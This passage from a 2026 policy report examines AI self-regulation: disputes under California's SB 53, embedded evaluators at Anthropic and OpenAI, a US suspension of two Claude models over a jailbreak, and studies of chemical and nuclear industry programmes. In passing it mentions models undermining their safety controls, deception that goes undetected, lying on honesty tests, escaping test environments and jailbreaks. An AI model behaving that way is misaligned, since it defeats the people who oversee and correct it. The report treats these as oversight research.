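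Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, although whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue. Gallagher, writing more than six weeks after the release, mentioned no action by the attorney general and pointed out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. OpenAI would also have a defence if accused of misleading the public, because the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. By contrast, the debris plan in the FCC's case against DISH specified a height in kilometres, so there was no need to argue about its meaning.

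Google faced a similar complaint in the same month. In its framework, it promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an update to a reasoning mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When Midas asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that its existing evaluations applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the update was already running on this newer model, which is plausible but not established.

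### METR's access at Anthropic

Both disputes depended on information that only the company had. Embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems, could supply some of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. The update linked the decision to the White House accord, whose signatories had promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

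The terms are fairly generous. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees are encouraged to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

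METR published its first findings three weeks later. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not only the narrow categories it had described in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them relied on redacted evidence.

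These redactions limit how far rivals can reassure one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace only if each can soon tell when the other speeds up. A rival would need to know, for example, how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, but the underlying details could also help that rival catch up. A trusted assessor may be the best solution, because it could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how the company does its research.

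METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, it judged that one of the company's Risk Reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). It criticised the report's use of a staff survey, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August edition. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a second opinion is valuable because, as Williams and Freund noted, a company can have reason not to admit crossing a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that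 models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can act as a real check, arguing that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts such employees. An accountant with ties this close to a client might have to give up the audit. However, Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and METR's published criticisms are evidence that it is not too friendly to find fault. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

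### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the arrangements differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limits |
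|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own safety training or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
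| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. It can also ask the assessors to delay publication.

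Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter arrangement, lasting six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff can study a few models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

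The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is a serious limit, because a developer's most capable models may spend weeks or months in internal use, and loss of control can begin during that time. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version of Transluce's findings, so someone with authority over the company should see them, but the public and rival developers will not.

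Critics think the programme falls well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably deter employees who want to report a problem discreetly.

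OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily, but agreed that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work more than an audit. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

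OpenAI can let these arrangements lapse, because the pilots run for a fixed time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An assessor that hopes to return has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. The audits required by Illinois should reduce this problem, because a large developer will need one every year even if it dislikes the last result. It may still be able to change auditors, however.

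### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government had already shown in June 2026 that it could take a model off the market without any of these schemes. It used export controls, which restrict the goods and technologies that can go to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

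Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in describing the evidence as weak.

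The suspension lasted 18 days. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (notice quoted by Willison, 2026). If the shutdown cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue over that period, the loss would be almost $100 million at revenue of $20 billion a year, or about a hundred times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

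The power to stop a product is therefore a much stronger threat than a capped fine, as it is for a satellite operator that needs a licence. But its use gave companies little guidance on what to do differently. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It supports letting the government block unsafe models through a clear statutory process. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. Such checks would help a company obey the next order but would not make its models safer.

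Officials can also use their discretion against safeguards. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A law with published criteria would limit what the government can demand as well as what companies can release.

### Fixed standards and flexible ones

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that SB 53's lack of detail is a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to choose the right standard. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge support that view. Its models soon outgrew the tests, so a law that had made them the standard in 2023 would have been out of date within about two years.

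xAI provides another warning about fixed numbers, although it chose the number itself. Its August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. A later model scored 49%, just inside the limit. The number made the breach easy to see, but it did not prevent an argument about scope. It was also a poor standard, since few people would trust an assistant that lies 49% of the time.

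Flexible rules, however, leave a regulator little to enforce if a company writes the rules, interprets them and judges its own compliance, as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows. Gallagher suggests borrowing from financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. These bodies could update a test in months, while a legislature might need years. But if companies can choose which body oversees them, the most lenient one may attract the most business, a known danger of third-party certification in the chemical industry.

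The other common objection is that rules burden only some countries' firms. This is a weak argument against the current state laws, which mainly require paperwork, but it would be much stronger against a standard that delayed releases by months. A foreign developer below California's revenue threshold could publish a capable model's weights without having to produce the framework the state requires, and someone planning a cyberattack could use that model instead. Satellite regulators can deny a foreign operator access to their markets, but that threat would do little to deter a developer that gives its model away.

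National rules are more useful for dangers that arise inside a company, even if other countries do nothing. A law requiring OpenAI to secure its test environments would reduce the chance of its models escaping, whatever developers in China did.

### Evidence of changed conduct

So far, the state laws have most clearly affected companies' documents. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework specifically for SB 53, so the law almost certainly caused it. Effects on safeguards are much harder to find. When OpenAI's conduct didn't match its framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the company responded by explaining the framework differently. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect.

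Assessors have changed what the public knows. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's word on whether its models had crossed the early warning threshold. NPR reports that METR's findings on faster research also raised concern in the field, and some people have called for new regulation. Twenty-five days after METR published the findings, Anthropic postponed its next training run. The findings may have contributed to that decision, but Amodei described the delay as a precaution, and OpenAI had slowed its own training in August, before its assessors arrived.

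The June order led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. It is doubtful that this made anyone safer if, as the company says, other models could do the same things.

Researchers could learn more by comparing developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with similar ones just below it. If the larger companies began testing more thoroughly after January 2026 and the smaller ones did not, the law would be a likely cause. But the comparison may never be conclusive because there are so few frontier developers.

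## Controlled studies of self-regulation in other industries

Chemical manufacturing has enough companies for a controlled comparison, unlike the orbital and AI industries. Since 1987, American chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions to a public register. Some plant owners joined a voluntary programme called Responsible Care and many did not, so researchers could compare the two groups' emissions.

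The chemical industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public had come to distrust the whole industry. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, including "ongoing" reductions in pollution, but the codes did not say how large the reductions had to be. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. By 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. AI safety frameworks leave developers similar freedom.

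### Selection bias

Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. Selection bias arises when the companies that join already differ from the others in ways that affect the result:

measured gap = effect of the programme + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose companies with old plants can cut pollution by 2% a year and companies with modern plants by 6%, and the programme adds one percentage point to any member's cut. If only the companies with old plants join, members cut 3% a year and non-members 6%, so the programme appears to do harm. If only the companies with modern plants join, members cut 7% and non-members 2%, so the programme appears to add five points instead of one.

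The Frontier Model Forum's high audit scores could reflect the second pattern. In the chemical industry, the first seems to have been more common.

### Responsible Care and pollution

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

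Companies that were dirtier than others in their type of business were more likely to join, as were large companies and those with well-known names. Once the programme began, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. But that test had little power to detect a difference, because few companies joined or left (there were 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996).

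In a separate calculation, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme led the control group to cut emissions too, and the comparison understates its benefit. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

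Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection bias more directly. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant in question. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure to clean up a New Jersey plant might make it worthwhile for Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so the programme is a more likely cause of any change there.

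On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

The main weakness is that the instruments may be less independent than the method requires. Dow, for example, might use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana cheaply. That would make members look cleaner, though, so it cannot explain the increase. Another instrument, membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed, is more doubtful, because long-standing members may have owned plants that were harder to clean up. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9% in pollution relative to plant size, but only in some versions of the calculation.

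King and Lenox suggested that a company might pollute more after joining an environmental programme because membership can work as a kind of insurance. If outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones, a careless company gets credit for belonging, faces less pressure, and can then reduce its effort.

### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66.

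The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the two methods give such different estimates. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe, while the instruments must satisfy the same demanding condition as before. The instrumental estimates are also puzzling, because the reduction in accidents related to process safety and breaches of the programme's codes, at 5.75 per 100 plants, is larger than the reduction in all accidents. Both sets of estimates still indicate that the programme reduced accidents among its members.

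The contrast with pollution probably arises because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King estimated that a typical serious accident lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%, and that a worker's death lowered it by about another 2.6 percentage points. The same self-interest leads operators of large satellite fleets to protect the altitudes they use, and it gives AI developers more reason to contain their models than to prevent misuse.

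### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the association announced that members would need certification from independent auditors. The scheme began in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared how emissions changed at members' and non-members' plants after certification began, a method called difference-in-differences. They also used instrumental variables to correct for companies' choice to join. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

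Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado found in their 2013 draft that, after 2005, emissions from members' plants fell no faster in percentage terms than those from non-members' plants. A simpler comparison could have suggested otherwise, because the gap in average emissions between the two groups shrank by about 58,000 pounds. Members had started with higher emissions, so the same percentage cut removed more pounds.

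The study may have missed some of the benefit. Members that began preparing after the 2002 announcement could have improved before the scheme started, which would make the later change look smaller. The researchers also had no membership records for 2002 to 2004, so in the draft they assumed that companies listed both before and after the gap had stayed in. Laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so there was less left for certification to add.

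*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) ran a similar comparison on 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect on accidents.

Part of the explanation is probably that, to certify a company, the auditors checked that it had a system for managing its environmental performance, and did not set a limit on emissions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the certification was modelled on ISO 14001, an international standard that also covers management systems. According to Vidovic and colleagues, two of the most systematic studies of ISO 14001 found that certified plants reduced pollution more than others.

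### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry adopted a much more demanding form of self-regulation. In December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said that each operator had become "a hostage" of every other, because an accident at one plant would affect them all. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged the institute a surprising success.

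The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO inspected every nuclear site every two years, with teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the operator under inspection. An inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the site, and ended in a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

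Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in private and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it immediately. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. The operators' joint insurance company also charged lower premiums for the best-rated sites. An operator that left INPO would have had to find equivalent oversight or risk losing its insurance.

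The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, could impose heavier penalties. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees sleeping on the job. The inspectors were not satisfied with the operator's response, and their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the operator's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

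Automatic emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell sharply over three decades, but the decline does not show how much INPO contributed. Almost every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no similar non-members for comparison. The accident also led to changes in government regulation, and operators would have gained experience with their reactors anyway. INPO is therefore useful as a case history of how the parts of a programme work together, but it cannot provide an estimate of the programme's effect.

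Case histories can also make self-regulation look more successful than it was. The oil spill commission described Responsible Care as a success too, and credited peer pressure among executives. The controlled studies support the claim of success for accidents but not for pollution.

### Inspection and sanctions

INPO's inspectors examined how people ran the plant, and after a bad result an operator could lose money or an executive could lose their job. Responsible Care began without outside inspection or penalties, and the inspections it later added examined management systems. The contrast suggests that an audit needs to examine the conduct that causes harm, and that failing it must have consequences. But the two industries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparisons within the chemical industry.

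The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers may resemble Responsible Care's certification more than an INPO inspection, because developers write the frameworks themselves.

AI companies would find it hard to copy INPO's use of inspectors from rival firms. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn a lot about how to compete with it. The oil spill commission expected similar worries about trade secrets in offshore drilling. Outside assessors such as METR avoid this problem, but they can assess only what developers give them access to. They could still hold a private meeting like INPO's, where they present each company's results to the chief executives of all the others.

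King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. The nuclear operators relied on an insurer and a regulator for much of the punishment. An insurer could tie an AI developer's premiums to an assessor's findings, but the threat would be weaker if the developer could switch to a more lenient insurer or go without insurance.

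### Does one company's accident hurt its rivals?

INPO's members had a strong reason to correct one another because they shared a reputation. Barnett and King measured how much chemical companies' reputations depended on one another, using the share prices of 735 companies after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. An accident at one company hurt other chemical companies' share prices more after Bhopal, and less after Responsible Care began.

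So the programme may have protected the industry's reputation while its members' plants polluted more than comparable ones. The evidence for this is only moderate, because memories of Bhopal would have faded in the 1990s anyway and the study had no control industry. Still, it points to a weakness in relying on reputation, since an industry can sometimes repair its image more cheaply than it can fix the problem.

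In AI, an accident at one company may help its rivals. When an American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models, its competitors' products stayed on sale and customers could switch to them. Nuclear operators had much less to gain from one another's trouble because government regulation limited competition between them. But if an AI model helped someone cause a catastrophe such as a pandemic, governments would probably restrict every developer, including the careful ones.

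Companies may therefore not discover that they share a reputation until after a disaster. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government already saw as untrustworthy or unsafe. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 could show whether AI has reached that point. If its shares usually fall after a safety failure at OpenAI or Google, investors think the companies share a reputation, and if they usually rise, investors expect Anthropic to gain customers. Researchers would need many incidents to tell, because share prices move for many reasons.

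### A regulator behind the norm

Andrew King, who worked on two of these studies, later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. INPO was backed by the threat of NRC regulation, and it told the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant.

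Offshore drilling provides some further evidence. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. The oil spill commission attributed the difference to regulation and safety culture. Many of the same companies operated in both regions, which removes much of the selection bias, but differences in the workforce or in how countries count deaths might explain part of the gap.

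AI now has outside assessors and a government that can force a model off the market, but the two are not yet connected. Under the current voluntary agreements, no assessor has a role like INPO's, where it would tell a developer what to fix and could take a serious problem to a regulator that can stop the work.

The US government based many of its oil drilling safety rules on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which is also the industry's main lobbying organisation. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already meet. The commission recommended that any new safety institute be separate from the lobbyists. AI companies also lobby over the laws that would govern them, so it would make sense to separate whoever sets their safety standards from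 their lobbyists too.
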